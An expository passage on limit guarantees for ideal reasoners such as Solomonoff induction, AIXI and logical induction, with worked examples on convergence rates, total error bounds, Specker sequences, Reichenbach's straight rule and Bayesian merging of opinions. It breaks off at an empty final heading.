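# Guarantees That Hold Only in the Limit: Solomonoff Induction, AIXI and Logical Induction

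## Three ideal reasoners and what is promised of them

Solomonoff induction, AIXI and logical induction are mathematical models of ideal reasoning. Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts by assigning probabilities to what comes next, given the data so far. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this idea to an agent that acts and collects rewards. Logical induction dates from 2016 and deals with a different kind of uncertainty, the kind a mathematician has about a conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted.

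None of the three is a practical program. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which is well understood but does not by itself show anyone how to build an engine. Such models are interesting because of the theorems mathematicians have proved about them, many of which are limit guarantees. A limit guarantee is a theorem that some good property holds from some time onward, or comes ever closer to holding as time goes to infinity, with no indication of when. The value of such theorems is disputed.

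### Predicting a sequence bit by bit

Solomonoff's setting is a sequence of zeros and ones that arrives one bit at a time. Before each bit, a predictor gives a probability that the next one will be a 1. To define a correct prediction, the theory supposes that the bits come from some probability measure. A measure μ assigns a probability to every finite string of bits. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of any string x is the sum of the probabilities of its two continuations:

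μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1)

The probability that a 1 follows x is then μ(x1)/μ(x). For a fair coin, every string of length t has probability 2^−t.

A computable measure is one whose values a program can calculate to any precision. A fair coin is computable, as is a coin that lands heads one time in three. Sequences with no randomness, such as the binary digits of π, are also included, since a measure can put all its probability on one sequence that a program can print. This class is very large, but Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that restricting attention to it is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate.

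A predictor that does not know which measure is at work can use a weighted average of several, called a Bayesian mixture. For example, a mixture might give "every bit is a 1" a starting weight of 1/4 and "a fair coin produces the bits" a starting weight of 3/4. Each 1 halves the weight of the coin hypothesis relative to the other. After five 1s in a row, "every bit is a 1" has a weight of about 0.91, and the mixture gives a sixth 1 a probability of about 0.96.

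Solomonoff's mixture brings in every program at once. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program p is 2^−|p|, where |p| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the program's weight. The mixture M assigns to a string x the probability that the computer's output begins with x, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write as a sum:

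M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which x is complete. The predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). Some programs print nothing after x, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can add up to slightly less than one.

The same object can also be described as a weighted average over hypotheses, in which simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A hypothesis μ can then have the weight 2^−K(μ). Because μ is one of the terms in the average, M(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ(x) for every string x. This property is called dominance, and Sterkenburg argues that it, more than any preference for simplicity, makes the predictor reliable. The exact weights are less objective than they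 look, because K depends on the choice of universal computer. Changing the computer alters K by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

The best-known promise about Solomonoff induction is that if the data come from any computable measure, then with probability 1 the predictions converge to that measure's own probabilities. (Hutter also proved a limit on how many more errors it makes in total than a predictor that knew the measure from the start.)

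Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, and an argument published by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 implies that no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. A program can produce a series of approximations to each prediction that eventually settles on the right value, but without showing how close the current approximation is. Such functions are called limit computable. Solomonoff induction therefore involves two limits, since the predictions approach the truth as the data grow, and a computer can only approach each prediction as its running time grows.

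### Planning for reward

AIXI replaces the passive predictor with an agent. In each cycle the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that determines how likely each observation and reward are, given everything the agent has done and seen. AIXI averages over environments as Solomonoff's predictor averages over measures. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents 2^−K as again the natural choice of weights.

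AIXI uses this mixture as its model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future reward. To calculate that total, it averages over the observations and rewards that might follow each available action, takes the best next action in each case, averages again, and so on through a tree of possible futures. A discount makes distant rewards count for less, so that the total over an endless future stays finite. The definition includes no separate rule for exploring. AIXI explores only when it calculates that the information is likely to bring more later reward than it gives up by exploring.

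The best-known guarantee for AIXI is that no other agent has a higher expected total reward on average over all computable environments, when the average uses AIXI's own weights. This follows almost directly from the definition of AIXI as the agent that maximizes that average. Genewein and colleagues stress that this does not mean AIXI earns the most in each individual environment. The guarantee concerns an average and does not involve a limit. The limit matters when one asks whether AIXI eventually does well in the particular environment it is in. In some environments it never does, by a theorem that *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper about a software demonstration of such agents, credits to Laurent Orseau and Jan Leike.

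AIXI is not computable either. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", because he took it to be only limit computable. Three years later, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI, as standardly defined, is not even limit computable. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and detecting the tie is too hard, even though either action would do. The other is the way the standard definition handles an infinite future. Leike and Hutter recovered limit computability by changing that part of the definition and letting the agent choose an action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

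### Prices on mathematical sentences

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1+1=2" logically implies that it is, and under the laws of probability no one may be less sure of a consequence than of what implies it. So a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be as certain of that digit as of 1+1=2, without having calculated anything. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out to describe good reasoning for someone who has not yet had time to work out all the consequences. They did this work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI.

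Logical induction relies on a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list of theorems that grows from day to day. In the standard example, the list for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner must assign sensible probabilities to sentences that the deductive process has not reached and may not reach for a very long time.

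Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 75% means a price of 75 cents, at which the reasoner must both buy and sell. The reasoner's opponents are traders, which are programs that each day produce a strategy for buying and selling shares at the current prices. A trader must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

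In one example from "Logical Induction", a trader knows some arithmetic and doubts the market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. The holdings are worth $3 if the conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader profits either way.

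The orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, for a sentence such as "this sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents", a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, leaving no price at which it would not trade.

Winning still has to be defined in a way that allows for the many sentences undecided on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems announced so far, by the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if it makes unlimited profit at limited risk, meaning that, over all time, these valuations never drop below some fixed floor but have no upper limit.

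Suppose the market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process announces the theorem, the trader could lose 50 cents on every share it has bought. After that, it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it spends $5 on ten shares each of two sentences, priced at 20 and 30 cents. Once the deductive process announces that at least one of the two is true, the holdings are worth at least $10. However, a trader that wins every round but keeps raising its stakes, so that its possible loss grows without limit, does not count as exploiting the market, however much it has made.

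A logical inductor is a computable sequence of daily prices that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists for every deductive process by constructing it, setting each day's prices to counter a growing pool of traders. Unlike Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, a logical inductor can be computed, though far too slowly to be used.

Logical induction's best-known guarantee is that if an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, one per day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, no matter how long the proofs are. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no proof covers all inputs at once. Running it on input n proves the claim for that n, but might take longer than anyone can wait. For all n after some point, a logical inductor gives the nth claim a high probability by day n, well before the run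 could finish. The guarantee does not specify where that point is.

### The objection and two replies

Critics object that theorems like these imply nothing about any system that runs for a finite time. Consider a predictor that ignores its data for the first 10^100 bits and then follows Solomonoff's mixture. It still converges on every computable measure, but nobody would ever see it predict anything well. In an online discussion titled *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a critic posting as IAFF User 240 made a similar objection to the definition of a logical inductor. The definition covers whether a trader can make an infinite profit but not how quickly the prices remove the opportunity, "throwing away any rate information". The prices come to reflect each pattern by some unknown date, but there may be no date by which they reflect all of them. Sterkenburg similarly objects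 that anyone using Solomonoff induction must settle for a computable approximation. Any such approximation loses the universal convergence that recommended the ideal, and the theory doesn't show which approximations do better in the short term.

Garrabrant and colleagues conceded much of this in their introduction, writing that the properties of their algorithm hold "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit" and calling the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Both sides accept the mathematics, so the disagreement is about what the theorems are good for.

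One reply from defenders is that a limit guarantee permanently rules out some failures. A market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever is not a logical inductor, and a predictor that never learns to predict a strictly alternating sequence falls short of Solomonoff's standard. It was not obvious beforehand that any computable method could avoid all the failures that the definition of a logical inductor forbids, and one defender in the online discussion valued the result mainly as an existence proof. IAFF User 240 allowed that the definition might serve as a sanity check, but raised the possibility, without calling it likely, that good performance at finite times requires some of the failures the definition rules out.

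The other reply is that limit results lead to results about rates. On this view, proving that a method converges is a first step, often a hard one, after which people can ask how fast it converges. One defender pointed out that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's classic theorem on how Bayesians with different starting opinions come to agree also gave no rates. The defender expected someone to find a bound on a logical inductor's accumulated errors, like those already standard in online learning theory. This reply is partly a forecast, so the work done since can count for or against it.

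## What a limit guarantee says, and what stronger guarantees add

"The predictions eventually become accurate" can describe several theorems, some much stronger than others. To tell them apart, let e_n be a predictor's error at step n, meaning the distance between the probability it gives and the correct one. Errors lie between 0 and 1. For example, on a sequence of all 1s, a predictor that gives the next 1 a probability of 0.9 has an error of 0.1.

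### Convergence and rates

The basic limit guarantee is convergence:

For every ε > 0 there is a step N such that, for every n ≥ N, e_n ≤ ε.

Under a limit guarantee, for every tolerance ε there is a step N after which the errors stay within ε. N can depend on ε, and the guarantee establishes only that such an N exists. If the data are random and the guarantee holds "with probability 1", N can also differ between runs of the data.

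A rate of convergence supplies the missing N. Neri and Powell (2022), in *A computational study of a class of recursive inequalities*, define it as a function φ that turns each tolerance into a step:

For every ε > 0 and every n ≥ φ(ε), e_n ≤ ε.

Suppose a predictor starts with an error of at most 1 and at least halves it at every step. After n steps the error is at most 2^−n, so ten steps are enough for a tolerance of 0.001. Any function larger than a rate is also a rate, so even a large overestimate is enough.

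Every convergent sequence has a rate in this sense, as Neri and Powell point out, because φ(ε) can be the first step after which the errors stay within ε. Proving that a rate exists therefore adds nothing to proving convergence. A theorem about rates is stronger only if it identifies the function. Requiring a computable rate, which is one that some program can calculate, is a further condition because some convergent sequences have no computable rate.

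### Adding up the errors

A total error bound limits the sum of all the errors:

There is a number C such that, for every n, e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n ≤ C.

This implies convergence. If the total is at most 5, the error exceeds 0.1 fewer than 50 times, and after the last of these it stays within 0.1. The bound limits the number of large errors but not their timing, so one might come at step 3 and the next at step 10^50.

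Many theorems use the sum of squared errors, including Solomonoff's central result as stated in Hutter (2005), *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*. For a Bayesian mixture in which the true hypothesis starts with weight w, *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* gives an upper bound of ln(1/w)/ε² on the expected number of steps at which the prediction is off by more than ε. Take the earlier mixture of "every bit is a 1" (weight 1/4) and a fair coin (weight 3/4), and suppose that every bit is a 1. With ε = 0.1, the bound is about 139 steps, but the mixture is off by more than 0.1 only at the first four steps.

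A bound C on the total error doesn't by itself give a rate of convergence, because the errors need not fall steadily. If the errors never rise, the nth error, e_n, is at most C/n, because the first n errors are each at least e_n and add up to at most C.

A regret bound compares a predictor with another one. Sterkenburg measures performance by log loss, which charges a predictor −log₂ p when it gave probability p to the bit that came. Let L_n be a predictor's total loss over the first n steps and L′_n the comparison predictor's. A regret bound is a function B for which

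For every n, L_n − L′_n ≤ B(n).

The proof for mixtures is short. The losses along a string add up to −log₂ of the probability the predictor assigns to the whole string. By dominance, a mixture assigns every string at least w times the probability that a member of weight w assigns it, so its regret against that member is at most log₂(1/w). In the example above, this bound is 2 bits. After five 1s, the mixture has lost 1.87 bits and the hypothesis "every bit is a 1" has lost none.

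This bound holds from the first step and on every sequence, with no assumption about where the data come from. However, it only limits how much worse a predictor does than those it is compared with. On a sequence of all 1s, a predictor that imitates a fair coin has no regret against a fair coin, yet its error stays at 0.5 forever. A mixture with low regret can also fail to converge on a sequence where one of its members converges. Sterkenburg considers requiring convergence on every such sequence but rejects this as too much to ask.

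### Three predictors of an endless run of 1s

Suppose three predictors are run on an endless sequence of 1s. The harmonic predictor errs by 1/n at step n. The late starter errs by 1 at each of the first 10^100 steps and makes no error after that. The squaring predictor errs by 1 at steps 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each step number is the square of the previous one, and makes no error at any other step.

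In the table below, regret is relative to a perfect predictor, and the loss is the error itself. Regret therefore equals total error, so a constant bound on regret also bounds total error.

| | Harmonic | Late starter | Squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors converge to 0 | yes | yes | no |
| Computable rate φ(ε), for ε below 1 | 1/ε, rounded up | 10^100 + 1 | none |
| Finite total error | no | yes, 10^100 | no |
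| Average error per step approaches 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Total error after a million steps | about 14.4 | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Total error after 10^100 steps | about 231 | 10^100 | 9 |

The squaring predictor fails to converge because another complete error always lies ahead, however rare these errors become, so no N works for a tolerance of 0.5. Its regret grows slowly, to at most log₂ log₂ n + 1 after n ≥ 2 steps. Convergence always brings the average error down to 0, but the squaring predictor shows that the converse is false.

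The harmonic predictor converges at a computable rate, but its total error grows without bound, taking about 1.5 × 10^43 steps to reach 100. So even a simple computable rate does not imply a bound on total error. Whether the total is finite also depends on the error measure, since the squares of the harmonic predictor's errors add up to only about 1.64. Solomonoff's predictor keeps even the total of unsquared errors finite on computable sequences. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) records a bound of k ln 2 plus a constant on this total, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence.

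The late starter meets every guarantee in the table, though a machine making a billion predictions a second since the Big Bang would not yet have made 10^27 of them. Over any stretch anyone could observe, it is the worst of the three predictors, and the squaring predictor, the only one that does not converge, is the best. Only the numbers in a guarantee, not its kind, can rank predictors by how well they do early on.

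### One pattern or a whole class

A predictor for a single known sequence is not much use. Theorems about learning cover a class of possible patterns, and this brings in another choice about the order of the quantifiers. Write e_n(μ) for the error at step n when the pattern is μ. Pointwise convergence means:

For every pattern μ and every ε > 0 there is an N such that, for every n ≥ N, e_n(μ) ≤ ε.

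Uniform convergence moves the pattern to a place after N:

For every ε > 0 there is an N such that, for every pattern μ and every n ≥ N, e_n(μ) ≤ ε.

In the pointwise version, each pattern has its own N, and there may be no upper bound on N across the class, whereas in the uniform version a single N must work for every pattern. Uniform convergence implies pointwise convergence, but some very easy problems allow only pointwise convergence. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, discusses an inquirer who wants to know whether all ravens are black and who may assume that any non-black raven will eventually turn up. An obvious method is to answer "yes" until a non-black raven appears and "no" from then on. In every possible case, this method eventually reaches the truth and stays there, so it converges pointwise.

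No method converges uniformly on this problem. Suppose a method were guaranteed to be correct in every world after N observations. It would have to answer "yes" after N black ravens, because all ravens might be black. But it would have the same data in a world where observation N + 1 is the first non-black raven, so it would answer "yes" there too and be wrong.

Even a uniform bound on total error does not guarantee uniform convergence. Consider the sequences that begin with some number m of 0s and continue with 1s forever, and a predictor that first predicts 0 and then always predicts that the last bit will repeat. Its total error is 1 on every sequence, because it makes exactly one mistake, at step m + 1. But m can be arbitrarily large, so there is no step by which the predictor has made its mistake on all of the sequences.

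The distinction also applies to rates. In machine learning, a uniform rate is a single bound on a learner's error that holds for every distribution the examples might come from. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) studies universal rates, in which the constants may depend on the distribution. An exponential universal rate, for example, bounds the error after n examples by C·e^(−cn), with constants C and c. Someone who does not know the distribution does not know these constants, so they cannot calculate how many examples are enough. Some problems allow an exponential universal rate but no uniform learning at all. According to *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024), the best universal rate for a class of concepts is either exponential, linear (error falling like 1/n) or arbitrarily slow.

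A further distinction concerns what a finite stretch of time can affect. A tail property is a property of an infinite history that no change to finitely many steps can alter:

If two histories differ at only finitely many steps, then either both have the property or neither does.

Convergence is a tail property, so changing the first 10^100 errors of a convergent predictor in any way would not stop it from converging. Having a finite total error and having a computable rate of convergence are also tail properties. If φ(ε) is a rate for the original errors and all the changes come before step M, then the larger of φ(ε) and M is a rate for the altered errors, and it is computable if φ is. "The total error is at most 5" and "the error stays below 0.01 after step 1,000" are not tail properties, because a few early changes can make the first false and a single change at step 1,001 can make the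 second false.

### A computable sequence with no computable rate

A program can sometimes generate a convergent sequence term by term even though no program can compute a rate of convergence for it. The standard examples rely on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly for every program.

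Number all programs 1, 2, 3, and so on, and give program i the weight 2^−i. Then define

s_n = the sum of 2^−i over all programs i ≤ n that halt within n steps.

Anyone can calculate s_n by running the first n programs for n steps each and adding the weights of those that have halted. The sequence never decreases, because a program that has halted stays halted, and it never exceeds 1, because the weights of all the programs add up to 1. A sequence that never decreases and has an upper bound must converge, so s_n approaches a number s, the total weight of all the programs that ever halt.

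To see why a rate is hard to find, suppose that program 1 halts after 3 steps, program 3 halts after 1,000 steps and no other program halts. The sequence is 0 for two steps, 0.5 from step 3 to step 999, and 0.625 from then on. An observer at step 900 has seen the same value for almost 900 steps and has no sign that it is about to change.

Now suppose that a program could calculate a rate φ for this sequence. The following procedure would then decide whether any given program i halts:

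1. Calculate φ(2^−(i+1)), and let N be this number or i, whichever is larger.
2. Run program i for N steps.
3. If it has halted, answer "yes". If not, answer "no".

The answer "no" is always right. By the definition of a rate, the terms added after step N total at most 2^−(i+1). If program i halted after step N, it would add 2^−i, which is twice that bound. A computable rate would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing's theorem rules out. Any overestimate of a rate is also a rate, so no computable function, however fast it grows, gives a safe waiting time for every tolerance.

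Mathematicians call this a Specker sequence, after the Swiss logician Ernst Specker. In *Nicht konstruktiv beweisbare Sätze der Analysis* (1949), Specker used an undecidable property other than halting. His example concerned the classical theorem that every increasing sequence with an upper bound converges. A constructive proof of that theorem would include a method for calculating a rate of convergence from the sequence, and his example showed that no such method exists. *Computability and analysis* (2012) credits him with establishing a claim that Turing had made earlier. *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via Reverse Mathematics* (2025) presents a compact modern version in which each term adds the weight of the next program on a computable list of programs that halt.

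The limit of a Specker sequence is not computable, but a computable sequence can lack a computable rate of convergence even when its limit is computable. Neri and Powell give an example that converges to 0, as prediction errors do, and describe the construction as essentially folklore. It yields a fourth predictor for the sequence of all 1s, the halting predictor. At step n, this predictor searches for the lowest-numbered program m ≤ n that halts after exactly n steps. If it finds one, its error is 2^−m, and otherwise its error is 0.

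A bound on total error, even one as small as 1, does not imply a computable rate of convergence. Each program halts at most once, so the halting predictor's errors add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 and therefore converge to 0. But if the rate were computable, one could again find, for any k, a step after which every error is at most 2^−(k+1). If program k halted after both that step and step k, it would cause an error of at least 2^−k, so if it is still running by then, it will run forever. This would give a way to decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

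The late starter has a computable rate and a total error 10^100 times as large. *Local stability of ergodic averages* (Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner, 2007) explains that whether a computable rate exists depends on predictability, not speed. It notes that a computable sequence of fractions that falls steadily to 0 always has a computable rate, however slow it is, because a program can run through the terms until one drops below ε. Steady movement alone does not guarantee a computable rate, because the Specker sequence moves steadily towards an uncomputable limit and has no such rate. A computable limit alone is not enough either, since the halting predictor's errors have one but do not fall steadily, and they also lack a computable rate. When no computable rate exists, mathematicians can often still compute bounds for a reformulation of convergence called metastability.

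### Three complaints about rates

When critics say that a limit theorem "gives no rate", they may mean that nobody has proved a rate, that no computable rate exists, or that the known rate is too slow to be useful. Each complaint requires different evidence to support it and different work to answer it.

The objection that nobody has proved a convergence rate applies only to what is known now, and a new proof can make it out of date. Miyabe (2025) wrote in *Rate of Convergence of Computable Predictions* that researchers had briefly discussed how fast optimal predictors of Solomonoff's kind converge but had not yet established it.

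When a method provably has no computable rate of convergence, better analysis of the same method cannot find one. Miyabe proved that no such rate exists for computable predictors that are sufficiently general, meaning that they dominate a certain other computable predictor. Their errors have a finite total but shrink more slowly than any computable function. Logical induction has no computable rate either. Getting a computable rate requires changing the method or narrowing the class of problems. Avigad and colleagues give an example using the long-run average of repeated measurements on a system that evolves under a fixed rule. These averages converge, but in general no program can calculate a rate, because a system may consist of separate compartments, each of which encodes whether a particular program halts. If the system is ergodic, meaning that it does not divide into separate parts in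 this way, a program can calculate a rate from a description of the system and the measurement.

When there is no computable rate, no single program gives a correct waiting time for every tolerance. But for any one sequence and tolerance, some N is large enough, and some program prints that N, even if nobody knows which program it is. The lack of a computable rate also doesn't imply that the wait is long or the errors are large, as the halting predictor shows.

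A known rate can still be useless. The late starter's rate is a constant that anyone can write down, so requiring a computable rate would not exclude it. Requiring a bound with acceptable numbers would, but which numbers are acceptable depends on the use. A method that needs a million observations may suit a program that reads text but be hopeless for someone who studies presidential elections. A poor bound may also reflect a weak proof rather than a weak method. The mixture that was off by more than 0.1 only four times had a guarantee that allowed 139 such errors.

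## The long-run defence of induction in philosophy and statistics

Philosophers and statisticians were arguing about limit guarantees long before Solomonoff proposed his predictor. The philosophical dispute goes back to David Hume's problem of induction, which is the problem of what justifies inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. Huber, in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, restates Hume's argument that nothing does. No deduction from past observations can establish that induction usually leads to true conclusions, because that claim also covers unobserved cases. An inductive argument for the claim would assume the principle it was meant to support.

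Huber's response is to prove instead that induction is a means to a particular end. Hans Reichenbach had taken this approach in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). According to Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* (2024), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had argued even earlier that anyone who persists with induction must eventually correct the errors it causes.

### Reichenbach's straight rule

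Reichenbach aimed to find the limiting frequency of an outcome, the number that its observed frequency approaches as observations continue forever. His straight rule estimates this limit as the frequency observed so far. If a coin has landed heads m times in n tosses, the estimate is m/n.

If the frequency has a limit p, the straight rule's estimate, m/n, converges to p. This follows from the definition of a limit, since for every ε > 0 there is a toss N after which m/n stays within ε of p. The frequency may have no limit. For example, in a sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the frequency of 1s keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. No method can find a limit in that case, so the straight rule does no worse than any other. Reichenbach concluded that the rule succeeds if any method can, which is a reason to use it even without knowing whether a limit exists.

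This guarantee is pointwise, because every finite record of tosses is compatible with every possible limit, so no single N works for all sequences. Infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. Suppose a coin has landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses, so the straight rule gives 0.6. Another rule gives 0.9 until the millionth toss and m/n from then on, and it finds the limit whenever the straight rule does. We could replace 0.9 with any other number and the millionth toss with any other, so convergence to the limit doesn't restrict what anyone should believe today. Rudolf Carnap raised this worry against Reichenbach in 1945.

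Reichenbach preferred the straight rule for its simplicity, but being easy to calculate doesn't make an estimate more accurate. His former student Wesley Salmon looked for better grounds. He required that the estimates for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes be non-negative and add up to 1. This excludes a rule that adds 0.1 to the observed frequency of every colour until the millionth draw from an urn, but not one that gives every colour the same estimate until then. So Salmon also required that estimates not depend on the choice of vocabulary. The equal-estimates rule violates this, because it gives red 1/2 if the vocabulary is "red" and "not red", and 1/3 if it is "red", "blue" and "green".

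Some strange rules satisfy both requirements. One of them uses only the first draw until the millionth, so if the first ball was red, its estimate is 1 for red and 0 for everything else. In 1968 Ian Hacking showed that adding a third requirement, that the order of the observations make no difference, leaves only the straight rule. The estimate for a colour seen m times in n draws can then depend only on m and n. It must be proportional to m, because the estimate for "red or blue" must be the sum of the estimates for red and for blue. An outcome seen every time must get 1, so the estimate must be m/n.

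However, this derivation works for each n separately and never uses convergence, so the argument no longer depends on the long run. It also needs a reason for ignoring the order of the draws, and someone who suspects that the urn's contents are changing has no such reason. Looking back in 1991, Salmon judged that such conditions had brought progress but not a complete solution.

Sterkenburg also finds Reichenbach's proposal unconvincing, but sees a similar strategy in the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures, which compares a mixture only with the predictors in its pool. Regret bounds are also central to a newer defence of induction, the "meta-induction" of the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. These bounds hold at every finite step, unlike Reichenbach's guarantee.

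### Bayesians who come to agree

Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence, so their conclusions depend partly on a prior, the probabilities they started with. A common defence is that enough evidence makes differences between priors disappear. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the classic theorem to this effect in 1962.

Let P and Q be two people's probabilities over infinite sequences of observations, and suppose that both people update on the same data. The theorem assumes that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. The conclusion is that, with Q-probability 1,

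the largest gap |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)|, over all events A, approaches 0 as n grows.

The events can concern the whole infinite future. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, the conclusion holds under both people's probabilities. Both are then certain beforehand that they will come to agree.

Absolute continuity is a strong assumption. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair, while Bob considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Ann gives probability 1 to the event that the limiting frequency of heads is exactly 1/2, while Bob gives it probability 0 because it is a single point in a continuous range. No data will change either number, so they will always disagree completely about this event. Yet if the coin is fair, their predictions of the next toss converge, because Bob's probability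 of heads is (m+1)/(n+2) after m heads in n tosses, and this approaches 1/2. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, study this weaker kind of agreement, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced.

Even when absolute continuity holds, the theorem gives no time by which two people will agree. Suppose two people each divide their belief between "every bit is a 1" and "the bits are fair coin flips". One gives the first hypothesis probability 1/2 and the other gives it 2^−1000. After 500 ones in a row, the first person is practically certain that the next bit is a 1, while the second still considers it a coin flip. About a thousand ones must arrive before the second person takes the first hypothesis seriously. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number makes the delay as long as one likes, and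 the theorem covers every such pair. Anyone who knows both priors can calculate the delay in this example without using the theorem.

Clark Glymour made a different objection in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). The guarantee holds with probability 1, but that probability is the Bayesian's own. Such theorems therefore prove that Bayesians are certain they will converge to the truth, but not that they will. John Earman called the results narcissistic for this reason in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). He also described people who give probability 0 to the same events as "equally dogmatic", and the theorems don't show that scientists who disagree meet this condition.

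Gordon Belot sharpened the objection in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). By a theorem of Paul Lévy, Bayesians give probability 1 to eventually approaching certainty of the truth about any hypothesis concerning the sequence. An example shows what this certainty can ignore. Someone gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to the hypothesis that the 0s in a sequence eventually stop. Under that hypothesis, the last 0 comes at step m with probability 1/(m(m+1)), and fair coin flips fill in the earlier bits. If the latest 0 so far came at step m, the odds in favour of the hypothesis after n bits are

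2^(n−m+1)/(m(m+1)) + 1/(n+1).

Now suppose the 0s come at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with 1s everywhere else. Just before step 1,024, this person is practically certain that the 0s have stopped. The 0 at step 1,024 cuts that probability to about 0.001, but 30 more 1s bring it back above 0.99, and the same happens at every later power of 2. The 0s never stop, so the person is almost certain of a falsehood at nearly every step. The prior gives this sequence probability 0, so the failure is compatible with Lévy's theorem.

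Belot proved that for a wide class of priors and hypotheses, the sequences on which a Bayesian fails to converge to the truth are typical in a topological sense, even though their total probability is 0. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) describes the resulting criticism that someone who expects to always converge seems to lack even minimal epistemic modesty.

Adam Elga replied in *Bayesian Humility* (2016) that the certainty comes from countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Bayesians who drop this rule can be less than fully confident that they will converge. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that Belot's topological standard is too strict. A sequence of coin tosses that is typical in the same topological sense has no limiting frequency of heads, so by this standard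 it would also be wrong to expect confidently that the frequency will settle down. This seems a good reason not to give topology priority over probability, but it does not answer Glymour's objection, which does not depend on topology.

### When Bayesian convergence has a computable rate

Another reply is that the failures are not arbitrary. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) proves that, for suitable classes of questions, convergence fails on exactly the sequences that are not random relative to the prior. A sequence is non-random in this sense if some effective test can mark it as atypical. The sequence with 0s at the powers of 2 is a simple example, since a short program prints it.

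The same paper contains theorems about rates. Suppose that the prior is computable and that a Bayesian estimates some quantity f that depends on the whole infinite sequence. The estimate after n bits is the expected value of f given those bits. For example, f might be 1 if any pattern on a computer-generated list ever appears, and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then the probability that one appears. The main theorem covers non-negative quantities that a program can approximate from below and whose expected value it can calculate. It applies to Schnorr random sequences, which have probability 1 under the prior, and has two parts:

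1. For every Schnorr random sequence and every such f, some program that can look up bits of the sequence calculates a rate of convergence.
2. If the sequence is also computably dominated, some program calculates a rate without looking at the sequence.

A sequence is computably dominated if every function that a program can calculate by looking up the sequence's bits eventually stays below some computable function. The theorem's second part follows from the first, because any function larger than a rate is also a rate. The program in the first part can differ between sequences, so the theorem does not give a Bayesian a procedure for finding out how long to wait.

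Huttegger and colleagues consider the second part good news, because it shows that a sequence can be random and still allow an effective way to determine how close one is to the truth. However, under a fair-coin prior, the computably dominated sequences have total probability 0, so a Bayesian with that prior is certain that the sequence is not one of them. The paper leaves open whether the remaining Schnorr random sequences also have computable rates.

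The answer is negative for a broader class of quantities f, those whose expected value must be finite but need not be computable. For some priors, every sufficiently random sequence has at least one such f for which the estimates converge without a computable rate. The proof uses the halting problem, as the examples in the previous section did. Ordinary Bayesian updating from a computable prior can therefore lack a computable rate of convergence, just as more exotic predictors can.

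### Le Cam's remark about sample sizes

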